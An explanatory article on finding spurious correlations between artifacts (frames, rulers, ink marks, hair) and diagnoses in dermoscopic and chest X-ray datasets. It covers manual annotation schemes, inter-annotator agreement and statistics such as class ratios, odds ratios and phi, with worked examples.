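# Finding Spurious Correlations in Medical Image Datasets by Manual Exploration and Expert Annotation

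## What are artifacts, and how can they become linked to a diagnosis?

Medical images often show things that are not part of any disease, such as rulers, ink marks, tubes and dark frames. If one of these appears more often with one diagnosis than with another, a computer program that learns from the images can learn to rely on it instead of the disease. Researchers look for these misleading links by looking through the images and recording by hand what each one contains.

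In photographs of skin lesions (moles and other marks on the skin), a frame around the image can become linked to a diagnosis. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025) report a frame, usually a dark one, on 521 of the 2,000 malignant (cancerous) images in their sample, but on only 104 of the 2,001 benign (harmless) ones. They also trained software to separate malignant lesions from benign ones. For one image, the software gave a probability of 0.99 that the lesion was benign. When they pasted a black frame over the edges of the same image, leaving the lesion unchanged, the software gave a probability of 0.81 that it was malignant.

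### Images, labels and classifiers

Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *In the Picture* that a medical image dataset often consists of images, such as chest X-rays, and a target label for each image, such as a lung disease. The label is usually based on more than the image. In a widely used 2020 dataset of 33,126 skin images, for example, doctors confirmed the diagnosis by examining tissue under a microscope, by agreement among experts, or by following the lesion over time.

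A classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, here benign or malignant. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and returns a probability for each class. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs labelled images through the network and adjusts the numbers to move the probabilities closer to the labels. This procedure doesn't identify which pixels belong to the lesion, so the network can reduce its error by using any pattern that helps separate the classes, which may include a frame.

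Developers test a network on images held back from training. For instance, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, randomly assigned 80% of about 21,800 skin images to training and 20% to testing. A good score on the held-back images shows that the network has done more than memorise its training examples, but not that it relies on the lesion. If frames are five times as common on malignant images in the training set, a random split will make them about five times as common on malignant images in the test set too.

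Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore solve the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. All three give the right answers on test pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on them cannot show which one the network uses. When the researchers moved the objects to new positions, they found that the network had learned position. For skin lesions, the equivalent is to test the classifier on pictures from another clinic, where frames may be rare or may surround every image.

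Studies in this literature often report AUC and F1 scores. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of images classified as malignant that are malignant, and recall is the share of malignant images that the classifier finds.

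Suppose a program calls an image malignant whenever it has a frame, and benign otherwise. On the 4,001 images above, it would call 625 malignant and be right about 521 of them, a precision of 0.83. It would find 521 of the 2,000 cancers, a recall of 0.26. Its F1 score would be only 0.40 because it misses so many cancers, and its AUC would be 0.60 if ties count as half. The frame alone is therefore a weak guide to the diagnosis. A network that combines it with real features of the lesion can still gain from it, and the test score does not show how much of the result came from the frame.

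### Artifact, spurious correlation and shortcut

An artifact is something visible in a medical image that is not a sign of the disease. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, list dark borders, staining, colour markers and rulers among those in skin images. Hair and drops of gel are also artifacts. Some artifacts appear regularly. For example, *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a skin classification method, reports a bright measuring ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of images in HAM10000, a popular skin lesion dataset.

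An artifact can have medical meaning without being a sign of the disease. A dermatologist's ink mark, for example, records a medical decision but does not affect whether the lesion is cancer. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Ensuring medical AI safety*. They also separate objects with a definite place in the picture, such as a ruler or a plaster, from diffuse effects, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness between scanners. Hand labelling deals mostly with the objects.

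A spurious correlation is a statistical link in a dataset between a feature and a diagnosis that does not come from the disease and may not hold in other datasets. Frames are spuriously correlated with malignancy if P(frame | malignant), the probability that a malignant image has a frame, differs from P(frame | benign) for reasons other than the cancer. An artifact that is equally common in both classes may still cover part of the lesion, but its presence alone does not help a classifier predict the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues include the correlation in their definition of a data artifact. Keeping the two separate is more practical for annotators, because they can see a ruler in a single image but need counts over many images to find a correlation.

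A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model has learned to use for its predictions. The term comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who apply it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A model can ignore a spurious correlation in a dataset, so finding one in the images does not show that the model uses it. Many researchers loosely write "confounder" or "bias" for any of the three, and Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues speak of "inserting bias" when they paste a frame onto a picture.

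### Skin images and the ISIC Archive

Much of the research uses dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions taken through a dermatoscope. This instrument, often handheld, suppresses reflection from the skin's surface so that deeper structures are visible. The main public source of these images is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), an effort to improve the diagnosis of melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. The archive holds more than 500,000 public images from clinical centres in many countries, and each centre used a variety of devices. In 2016 ISIC began holding yearly challenges in which research groups compete to build the best classifier on a common dataset, and these datasets have become standard in research on skin cancer software.

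ISIC screens incoming images for privacy and quality, but frames, rulers, pen marks, hair and gel drops are still common in the challenge data. They seldom make an image less useful to dermatologists, who know to look past them.

### How an artifact comes to go with a diagnosis

An artifact can become linked to a diagnosis through the patient's care, the device or clinic that produces the image, or the choice of images for the dataset. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists similar causes for skin image datasets: different devices and hospitals, differences between patient groups, uneven image processing, and tags added to only some classes.

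Some artifacts come from the care process, because doctors act on what they suspect and their actions leave traces in the image. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma often marks the lesion with ink before a biopsy (removing tissue for examination). Ink therefore appears mainly on suspicious lesions, which are more likely to be cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), a study of a commercially approved classifier, suggests that a predominance of ink marks among the melanoma images in its training data may have led the network to associate ink with melanoma. Rulers can become linked to cancer in the same way. According to *Interpretations are useful* (2019), doctors often lay a ruler beside a lesion they have judged to be cancerous to show its size. In chest X-rays, the trace may be a treatment, such as the drain that doctors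 place in the chest for a collapsed lung.

In all these examples, the artifact reflects the judgement of a doctor who has already seen the patient. The link between artifact and diagnosis may even hold across many hospitals, because their doctors work in similar ways. But it does not help with patients whom nobody has yet examined, marked or treated, for whom a classifier would matter most.

**The device or clinic.** Frames come mostly from the equipment. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) explains that a dermatoscope's lens is circular while the photograph is rectangular, so the corners stay dark unless the photographer zooms in or crops the picture. Some of the most expensive dermatoscopes leave the dark corners in, while one of the cheapest gives a rectangular view from which they are easy to remove. The ISIC images come from scanned slides,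 video stills and dedicated cameras, with lenses 10 to 30 millimetres across, some glass and some plastic, and a few of them scratched or dirty.

Differences in equipment can link an artifact to a diagnosis because clinics see different mixes of patients. Suppose that one clinic's camera leaves a frame on every picture and 40% of its lesions are malignant, while a second clinic's camera never leaves a frame and 10% of its lesions are malignant. Within either clinic, the frame is unrelated to the diagnosis. But if 1,000 pictures from each clinic are pooled, 400 of the 500 malignant images (80%) have a frame, compared with 600 of the 1,500 benign ones (40%), so frames are now correlated with malignancy. The 2020 challenge data came from several centres, including, according to ISIC, Memorial Sloan Kettering, Melanoma Institute Australia and the universities of Queensland, Vienna, Athens and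 Barcelona.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token that the hospital placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, so the classifier could predict the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

Lesion size, as well as the clinic, may cause frames. Pewton and colleagues note that when a lesion is very large, the dermatologist may be unable to zoom in far enough to remove the dark corners without cutting off part of the lesion. If large lesions are more often malignant in a given collection, frames will be correlated with malignancy there even when every picture comes from the same camera. Counting frames is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

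An artifact can become linked to a diagnosis when people assemble a large collection from smaller ones, because a smaller collection may contain only one kind of patient. The best-known case in the ISIC Archive concerns large coloured patches beside the lesion. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces them to a study of moles in children, whose researchers placed the patches next to healthy lesions. When the archive added that study's images, it gained many pictures with patches, none of which showed cancer. Nauta and colleagues, who describe the patches as colour calibration charts, found them only in benign images in the data they retrieved. A classifier that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion will score well on such data, but it may miss a melanoma photographed beside a similar chart.

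Even careful curation can link an artifact to a diagnosis. Pewton and colleagues wanted a training set without dark corners and with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. Removing the images with dark corners left them with 1,493 fewer melanomas than other lesions. They added 220 melanoma images from a different dataset, then removed images of other lesions until the classes were equal. Any visible peculiarity of the second dataset would now appear only in melanoma images. Geirhos and colleagues argue that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues warn that merging datasets from different sources can itself produce shortcuts.

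### The method in brief

In manual data exploration, people inspect a dataset image by image to find features that may mislead a model. The phrase appears in the abstract of a dissertation from Gdańsk University of Technology by Mikołajczyk-Bareła (2023), *Data augmentation and explainability for bias discovery and mitigation in deep learning*. The dissertation presents "laborious manual data inspection" of a skin lesion dataset as a way to discover bias, and proposes a semi-automatic alternative. In the same month, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) used the phrase in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* for the first step of their procedure, in which they search for possible biases. The practice is older, and *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) drew on 6,000 real and computer-generated images that a trained annotator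 had labelled by hand for hair, frames, rulers and other artifacts.

Researchers first look through a sample of images from each class and note whatever is visible besides the disease. From these notes and earlier literature, they list the artifacts and define each one clearly enough that two people would label a faint shadow in the corner the same way. One or more annotators then record which of the listed artifacts appear in each image in the sample. For each artifact, the researchers compare how often it appears in each class, such as the share of malignant images with a frame against the share of benign ones. A large difference indicates a possible spurious correlation. To test whether a trained classifier uses the artifact, the researchers add it to images that lack it, or remove it from images that have it, and see whether the predictions change.

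## How are artifacts labelled by hand?

Hand labelling has five steps. Researchers browse a random sample of images from each class, write an annotation scheme, label new images with it, measure how closely two annotators agree, and resolve their disagreements. An annotation scheme lists the artifacts to label, defines each one, and gives rules for doubtful cases. Published studies often describe only some of these steps, and a few skip the first because earlier papers have named the common artifacts.

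### Looking through a sample

The first step produces a list of candidates, so the researcher takes notes freely instead of choosing from fixed categories. *RadQC*, a free desktop program for checking the quality of radiology images, suits this step. The reviewer skips acceptable images, flags the others as having a minor or major problem, and types the reason in free text. Reasons that keep coming up, such as a tube or a letter in the corner, are candidates for the scheme. The program runs entirely on the reviewer's computer, so patient images don't have to leave the hospital.

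Researchers need to sample each class separately, because one class is usually much smaller than the other. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* used 37,648 real skin images, of which 5,106 were malignant. A random sample of 200 of these would contain only about 27 malignant images. The researchers labelled 1,000 real images from each class.

The sample must also be large enough to include rare artifacts. Suppose that a share p of the images in a class contain a certain artifact. The chance that one randomly drawn image lacks it is 1 − p, and the chance that n such images all lack it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting the artifact at least once is therefore:

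1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.5% of the images contain the artifact, a sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of including it. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires 3/p images, where p is the fraction of images with the artifact. That is 60 images for an artifact in 5% of the dataset, 300 for 1%, 600 for 0.5%, and 3,000 for 0.1%. A single odd image seldom suggests a pattern, so researchers may want to see the artifact twice. A sample of 600 gives an 80% chance of that when p is 0.5%.

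The formula holds only for a random draw. Someone who opens the first 600 files in a folder may see images from a single clinic. The formula also gives only the chance that the artifact appears in the sample, and the viewer may still miss it. *Revealing the Myths of Pre-Processing and Augmentation in Skin Images*, a talk by Yap at an ISIC workshop, describes a labelling project in which people inspected every skin image under 600x magnification. Few groups could do that for tens of thousands of images.

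Other ways to find candidates include reviewing the literature and consulting experts in the field, as Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues suggest. For chest X-rays, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, relied on a team of radiologists and data scientists to list the features that might mislead a model. Using an existing list saves time, but it directs annotators to artifacts that other people have already seen.

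### Writing the annotation scheme

Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros took their list from the literature and sorted the artifacts into four groups:

- Hair includes thick and thin hair of any colour from light blond to black. The annotator also recorded whether it was normal, dense (covering a significant part of the image) or short (shaved).
- Frames are black and white round markings around the lesion, black rectangular edges, and vignettes, in which the picture darkens towards its edges.
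- Rulers may have any shape or colour and may be fully or partly visible.
- "Other" takes in everything less common, including gel or air bubbles, ink and pen marks, patches, paper, dates and numbers, parts of the background, light reflections and dust.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, used seven narrower labels, which they chose in advance as possible "culprits" behind bias. They labelled 2,594 images from a 2018 ISIC dataset and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a collection for training dermatologists. The two schemes would treat the same image differently:

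| Visible in the image | Mikołajczyk and colleagues | Bissoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners or a vignette | Frame | Dark corner |
| White border | Frame | No label of its own |
| Hair | Hair, with three subtypes | Hair |
| Ruler | Ruler | Ruler |
| Bubbles in the gel | Other | Gel bubble |
| Edge of the gel | Other | Gel border |
| Ink | Other | Ink marking or staining |
| Patch on the skin | Other | Patch |
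| Date, dust or reflection | Other | No label of its own |

Broad groups make labelling faster, but they can hide a correlation. In the four-group scheme, "other" applied to 603 of the 2,000 real images, more than rulers (498) or frames (308). This group mixes artifacts with different causes. Doctors make ink marks when something looks suspicious, while gel bubbles depend on how someone applied the gel. If ink were more common on malignant images and bubbles on benign ones, the differences could cancel out in the total for "other".

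Narrow labels avoid this, but they require more decisions per image and leave fewer cases for each label. Some labels may have no cases in a given dataset, as when Bissoto and colleagues found no gel borders or patches in the Atlas images. Such an absence is still useful to know about, because a classifier that learned to rely on patches in the ISIC images could not use them in the Atlas. A reasonable compromise is to label narrowly and combine groups later if the counts are too small, since splitting a broad label requires looking at the images again.

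A definition also needs rules for doubtful cases. Pewton and colleagues define dark corner artifacts as dark regions around the edges of the image, which can vary in intensity. Most come from the round lens of a dermatoscope pressed against the skin. Pewton and colleagues also include a second type, which can appear when a photographer uses a non-contact dermatoscope on an uneven part of the body. If the lesion is on the ear, for example, the camera's exposure and focus settings can make the area behind the ear come out black. Other annotators might label that area "background", so the scheme should specify which label to use. There is a case for recording the two types separately, because the first reflects the device and the second reflects where the lesion is on the body. The photographer may also put a card around the ear to help the camera, and annotators need to know whether to label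 the card as a patch.

Some schemes grade an artifact instead of only noting its presence. Yap describes four grades for dark corners, by how much of the image they cover: small (1 to 24%), medium (25 to 49%), large (50% or more) and "other" (less than 1%). The "other" grade is for images whose dark corners may be difficult to detect.

Grades would have helped with the computer-generated images that Mikołajczyk and colleagues labelled. All the frames on the benign images were faint vignettes or rectangles a few pixels wide, while the malignant images had large round frames or strong vignettes. A plain "frame" label does not record this difference. The difference also matters for later tests, because the same researchers found that thin and large frames usually shifted a classifier's predictions in opposite directions.

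### Yes/no labels and masks

The simplest label is a yes or a no for each artifact in each image. Buler, Buler and colleagues (2026), in *A Holistic Approach to Multi-Modal Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, released 57,630 such labels for another 2018 ISIC dataset, covering artifacts such as hair, rulers and the fluids doctors put between the skin and the lens. Yes/no labels are enough to compare how often an artifact appears in each class. Software can also extend them to more images. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) trained one classifier per artifact on Bissoto and colleagues' hand labels, then applied them to the larger 2019 ISIC dataset.

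A mask is a second image of the same size that shows where the artifact is, with white pixels for the artifact and black pixels everywhere else. With masks, researchers can measure how much of the picture an artifact covers and check whether it touches the lesion. They can also cut the artifact out of one picture and paste it into another, as Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues did with 411 existing masks of rulers. Researchers can easily convert a mask into a yes/no label by checking whether it has any white pixels, but they can't recover a mask from the label.

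Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, made masks for the 2019 ISIC dataset, which has 25,331 images. Their annotators checked every image for black, purple, green, red or blue ink on the skin, hair or lesion. When they found ink, they opened the image in an editor such as Photoshop or GIMP, laid a black layer over it and made the layer partly transparent. They traced the ink with a bright green brush, which stands out against black, and then made the layer opaque again, leaving only the green marks on a black background.

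For vignetting, the annotators marked the clear area rather than the shadow. They laid a white layer over the image, drew a small black circle on it and made the layer partly transparent to see the image beneath. They then moved and enlarged the circle until it covered everything free of shadow. When they made the layer opaque again, the shaded border was white and the clear centre black. This method is quick and suits the round view of a dermatoscope. A circle would fit a black rectangular edge poorly, but the four-group scheme counts such edges as frames.

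Hair takes much longer to trace because the strands are thin and overlap. Wegley and colleagues therefore used ChimeraNet, an existing neural network, to draw first versions of the masks for hair and rulers, which annotators corrected where necessary. On images from HAM10000, ChimeraNet classified 98.23% of the pixels correctly, but its Jaccard index was only 0.65. The Jaccard index is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not overlap. The accuracy overstates the quality of the masks, because most pixels contain no hair and even a blank mask would get those right. Given the Jaccard index, annotators could still have a good deal to correct.

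Wegley and colleagues found vignetting in 9,187 images (about 36% of the dataset), ruler marks in 3,445 (about 14%) and ink in 621 (about 2.5%). A quick look could miss the ink, but a random sample of about 120 images would have a 95% chance of including at least one image with ink.

The figure for vignetting is much higher than in the four-group scheme, where the annotator recorded frames on 25% of the malignant images and 6% of the benign ones. The samples differ, since Mikołajczyk and colleagues also used the 2020 dataset, but part of the gap may come from how dark a corner had to be before each team counted it. Comparing artifact counts from different schemes is therefore risky, even when the artifacts have similar names.

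### Labelling fresh images

Once the scheme is ready, annotators should apply it to images that nobody used to write it. People often add an artifact to the list because they noticed it more in one class than in the other, and some of these differences are accidents of the sample. Suppose that researchers compare 20 independent features, none of them linked to the diagnosis, and note any difference so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. The probability that they note at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Counting in the same images would repeat an accidental difference, while in fresh images it will usually shrink or disappear.

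Images that weren't used to write the scheme also give a fairer measure of agreement. Two annotators who have already discussed an image are likely to give it the same label even if the written definition is unclear.

Ideally, the fresh images also come from different patients. The 2020 ISIC dataset has about 16 images per patient on average, and photographs of one patient may share a camera, a ruler and the same body hair. Selby and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly selecting one X-ray per patient, which, together with their other criteria, reduced 65,149 X-rays to 21,862. Yap reports that the ISIC datasets contained duplicate images, both within and between the training and test sets, so an image used to write the scheme could also reappear among those counted.

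Taking the labelling scheme from earlier papers doesn't fully solve this problem, because many of them studied ISIC images. A new count in the ISIC Archive may therefore include the images in which someone first noticed the artifact.

Annotators should not see the diagnosis while they label. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues list observer bias, in which annotators' own opinions guide their labels, among the four most common biases in data. An annotator who expects frames on malignant images may look harder for faint ones there. Suppose that 10% of the images in each class have an obvious frame and another 10% have a faint one. An annotator who counts the faint frames only on malignant images will record frames on 20% of the malignant images and 10% of the benign ones, although frames are equally common in both classes.

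To prevent this, the person preparing the images can shuffle the classes together and remove the diagnosis from file and folder names. Shuffling also spreads any change in the annotator's habits over both classes. If someone labelled all the benign images first and became stricter with practice, the change would look like a difference between the classes.

These precautions are not perfect, because a dermatologist may guess the diagnosis from the lesion, and covering the lesion would hide any artifact on top of it. Neither Mikołajczyk and colleagues nor Wegley and colleagues mentions hiding the diagnosis from their annotators. Hiding it matters less during the first look through the data, when the aim is only to collect candidate artifacts, and seeing the classes side by side may even help.

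### Measuring agreement

To check whether the scheme is clear, two annotators independently label some of the same images. The share of images on which they agree can be misleadingly high when an artifact is rare, because both will answer "no" almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose that annotators A and B each look for frames in the same 100 images:

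| | B: frame | B: no frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: frame | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| A: no frame | 4 | 70 | 74 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 70 = 90 images, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.90. To find the agreement expected by chance, imagine that each annotator had given out the same number of "frame" labels at random. A uses the label for 26% of the images and B for 24%, so both would use it on 0.26 × 0.24 = 0.062 of the images. Both would answer "no frame" on 0.74 × 0.76 = 0.562 of them. The expected agreement p_e is the sum, about 0.625. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

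κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less.

With only 100 images, the estimate is rough. A common approximation for its standard error is √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e), which here is 0.03/0.375, or 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.89.

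Kappa is harder to interpret when an artifact is rare. If, out of 100 images, A and B both see ink on one, each sees it alone on two others, and neither sees it on the remaining 95, they agree on 96% of the images. Yet kappa is only 0.31, because they would agree on 94% by chance alone. Kappa would also change a lot if either annotator changed their mind about one or two images. It would therefore help to publish the four counts along with kappa, and to check agreement on a sample with enough examples of each artifact.

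One trained professional, with over four years' experience of the ISIC collection and its biases, labelled the artifacts. Mikołajczyk and colleagues checked agreement on what they call a small subsample and report a mean kappa of over 0.70. Agreement was highest for rulers and lowest for "other", as one would expect, since a ruler has straight edges and regular marks, while "other" requires the annotator to look for dust, reflections, bubbles and several more unrelated things at once. They don't report kappa for each group, so agreement on "other" may have been well below the mean, and correlations involving it deserve more caution than those involving rulers.

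Labels can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because two annotators who both overlook pale hair will agree about it. A kappa for whole-image labels also does not measure whether two masks have the same outline. The Jaccard index is better for that.

### Settling disagreements

Annotators usually settle disagreements by discussing the image or by asking a third, more experienced person to decide. They should calculate kappa before doing so, because labels changed after a discussion are no longer independent. If several disagreements have the same cause, such as uncertainty about faint shadows, the scheme needs a new rule, which the annotators also have to apply to the images they have already labelled.

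Wegley and colleagues checked their masks in three stages. First, the annotators met regularly to agree on how to tell surgical ink from debris and where the shadow of a vignette ends. Next, they went through the vignetting masks image by image and corrected those in which the white area cut into clear skin or failed to cover the dark border. They also spot-checked the ink masks for marks that were missed or traced too generously. Finally, three independent reviewers inspected the ink masks and two inspected all the vignetting masks. They resolved disagreements with senior investigators.

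This is more checking than most artifact labels receive, but Wegley and colleagues report no kappa or other measure of agreement, so users of the masks cannot tell how often the reviewers disagreed. Inspecting a finished mask is also a weaker test than drawing a second one independently, because reviewers may accept a doubtful edge that they would have drawn elsewhere. The final audit covered ink and vignetting, so the labels for hair and rulers depend more on ChimeraNet.

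Some labels need only one annotator. Selby and colleagues considered their task unambiguous and gave it to one trainee radiologist with four years' experience of chest X-rays, supervised by a specialist with 15 years' experience. That is reasonable for a question such as whether an X-ray shows the chest from the front or the side. It would be harder to justify for a faint vignette, and researchers cannot measure agreement between annotators when only one person labels the images.

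### Labelling tools

Annotators can keep their labels in a spreadsheet, but a dedicated program is faster and prevents some mistakes. Selby and colleagues built a free program called *SpeedyAnnotate* to label their X-rays. It shows one image at a time beside a set of checkboxes that the user defines at the start. Each box has three settings, stored as 0 for no, 1 for uncertain and 2 for yes. The annotator can also draw a rectangle around a finding, which takes less time than drawing a mask and still records roughly where the artifact is. Keyboard shortcuts move to the next image, zoom in or invert the greys. The annotator can also change the brightness range, which can bring out faint details. The program saves a backup every five minutes.

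The "uncertain" setting is useful because it identifies images for which the scheme has no clear rule. Before counting, researchers have to decide whether to treat these answers as "yes", treat them as "no" or leave them out, because each choice can give a different result.

Two annotators can load the same settings file to work from the same list of artifacts. A separate mode then shows only the images on which they disagree, with both sets of labels, and lets a person choose which to keep. This saves time, but the person cannot change a label on which both annotators agree, so an artifact that both overlooked remains unlabelled. The mode also ignores choices made with radio buttons, which let the annotator pick one option from several, and it does not let the person add new rectangles. If the two annotators used different settings, the program crashes.

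Selby and colleagues used the labels to train and test AutoQC, a set of programs that check and standardise chest X-rays before anyone trains a diagnostic model on them. Their data came from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC works in four stages. Among other things, it corrects rotated images, crops empty borders, and removes letters and other marks that hospitals add. It then marks unsuitable X-rays for exclusion or for review by a person. In tests on X-rays from datasets not used in development, it removed all the added marks from 88.5% of the images and some from 2.3%, and failed on 0.4%. Most of the rest had no marks to remove. It wrongly painted over part of the lungs in about 0.5% of the images because of jewellery or metal on clothing.

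AutoQC was less reliable at recognising poor images. It found only 34% of those that people had labelled as poor, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels. When Selby and colleagues left out images with these faults, it found all the remaining poor images.

The project also showed why people need to label the images instead of relying on the information stored with them. The files had a field that often describes the direction from which the X-ray was taken, but only 56.5% of the files gave the direction there. In 2.9% of those files, the field would have led a user to label a side view as a frontal view.

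## How do the labels show that an artifact goes with a diagnosis?

To find out whether an artifact goes with a diagnosis, researchers compare the share of labelled images that contain it in each of the two classes. These shares are easy to calculate, but it is harder to judge how strong the link is, how it would look in a collection with fewer cancers, and whether it comes from the patients' disease or from the clinics that took the pictures. These difficulties all arise in the 4,001 skin images that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues analysed. About half of their labels came from the earlier project with four groups of artifacts (hair, frames, rulers and "other"), and they added the rest themselves.

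### Counts, artifact ratios and class ratios

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues use three measures. The cardinality of an artifact is the number of images in a class that contain it. The artifact ratio is the cardinality divided by the number of annotated images in that class. The class ratio is the artifact ratio in one class divided by the artifact ratio in the other, here malignant divided by benign.

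Frames appear in 521 of the 2,000 malignant images (26.05%) and 104 of the 2,001 benign images (5.20%), so they are about 5.01 times as common in the malignant class.

| | Benign (2,001 images) | Malignant (2,000 images) | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 104 (5.20%) | 521 (26.05%) | 5.01 |
| Other | 426 (21.29%) | 818 (40.90%) | 1.92 |
| Ruler | 422 (21.09%) | 586 (29.30%) | 1.39 |
| Hair | 958 (47.88%) | 868 (43.40%) | 0.91 |
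| None | 538 (26.89%) | 268 (13.40%) | 0.50 |

A class ratio of 1 means that the artifact is equally common in both classes. Differences are easy to underrate when the ratio is below 1, because all such ratios fall between 0 and 1. The ratio of 0.50 for images without any artifact represents as large a difference as a ratio of 2, but in the opposite direction.

An image can contain several artifacts, so the counts can add up to more than the number of images. On average, a malignant image has 1.40 of the four kinds of artifact and a benign image has 0.95. The rows are not independent evidence, because a clinic that often leaves frames in its pictures may also often use rulers.

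In the table by Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues, rulers appear on more of the malignant images than of the benign ones, although they write that their new labels support earlier research linking rulers to benign lesions. That statement fits their tests of trained classifiers better, because pasting in a ruler mostly moved predictions from malignant to benign. A classifier can evidently associate an artifact with the opposite diagnosis from the one the label counts suggest, which is one reason to test the two separately.

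### How certain is the ratio?

Another sample from the same pool of images would give a slightly different class ratio. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the ratio could plausibly vary through the luck of the draw. Ratios are lopsided (they can rise without limit but cannot fall below 0), so statisticians calculate the interval on the natural logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error for frames is:

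√(1/521 − 1/2,000 + 1/104 − 1/2,001) ≈ 0.103

The natural logarithm of 5.01 is 1.61. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an interval from 1.41 to 1.81, and exponentiating the endpoints gives a class ratio between 4.1 and 6.1. Chance alone is very unlikely to have produced the difference. The largest term under the root is 1/104, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of framed benign images. Labelling more benign images would narrow the interval much faster than labelling more malignant ones.

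This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but images from one clinic tend to have the same kind of border, so the hundredth adds less information than the first. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per clinic and ρ is the correlation between images from the same clinic. Suppose each clinic supplied 300 images and ρ was only 0.05. The variance would be about 16 times as large and the standard error four times as large, so the interval would widen to about 2.2 to 11.2, which is still clearly above 1.

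Labelling mistakes can also change the class ratio, even when they are equally common in both classes. If the annotators overlooked a fifth of the frames in each class, both artifact ratios would be a fifth too low, but the class ratio would stay the same. False alarms would change it. If the annotators recorded a frame on 3% of the images that had none, the true artifact ratios would be about 2.3% for benign images and 23.8% for malignant ones, and the true class ratio would be about 10. False alarms would make up more than half of the frames recorded in the benign class but only a small part of those in the malignant class, which moves the measured class ratio towards 1. A vague definition of a frame can therefore make a real link look weaker than it is.

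### Why a fivefold ratio can be a modest correlation

Bissoto and colleagues compared seven hand-labelled artifacts with the diagnosis and called the correlations "modest". That sounds inconsistent with a fivefold ratio, but the two descriptions can fit the same data. The full counts for frames show why:

| | Frame | No frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 521 | 1,479 | 2,000 |
| Benign | 104 | 1,897 | 2,001 |
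| Total | 625 | 3,376 | 4,001 |

The odds ratio compares an artifact's odds in the two classes instead of its shares. The odds of a frame are 521/1,479 = 0.352 for a malignant image and 104/1,897 = 0.055 for a benign one, so the odds ratio is about 6.4. It is close to the class ratio when an artifact is rare in both classes and further from 1 than the class ratio when the artifact is common. The odds ratio also has no upper limit, whereas the class ratio for hair could not exceed 2.1 even if every malignant image had hair, because 48% of the benign images show it.

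The phi coefficient (φ) is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes/no variables. It is 0 if frames and malignancy are unrelated, and 1 if every malignant image has a frame and no benign image does. With the four inner cells of the table:

φ = (521 × 1,897 − 1,479 × 104) / √(2,000 × 2,001 × 625 × 3,376) ≈ 0.29

Bissoto and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which gives the same number as φ when both variables are yes or no.

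Phi is low because it is calculated from all the images, and 1,479 of the 2,000 malignant ones have no frame. Even if all 625 frames were on malignant images, φ would reach only 0.43, while the class ratio would be infinite. The maximum φ is lower for rarer artifacts. If frames were a tenth as common in both classes (0.52% of benign images and 2.6% of malignant ones), the class ratio would still be 5, but φ would be 0.08.

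| | Class ratio (95% interval) | Odds ratio | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 5.01 (4.10 to 6.13) | 6.43 | 0.29 |
| Other | 1.92 (1.74 to 2.12) | 2.56 | 0.21 |
| Ruler | 1.39 (1.25 to 1.55) | 1.55 | 0.09 |
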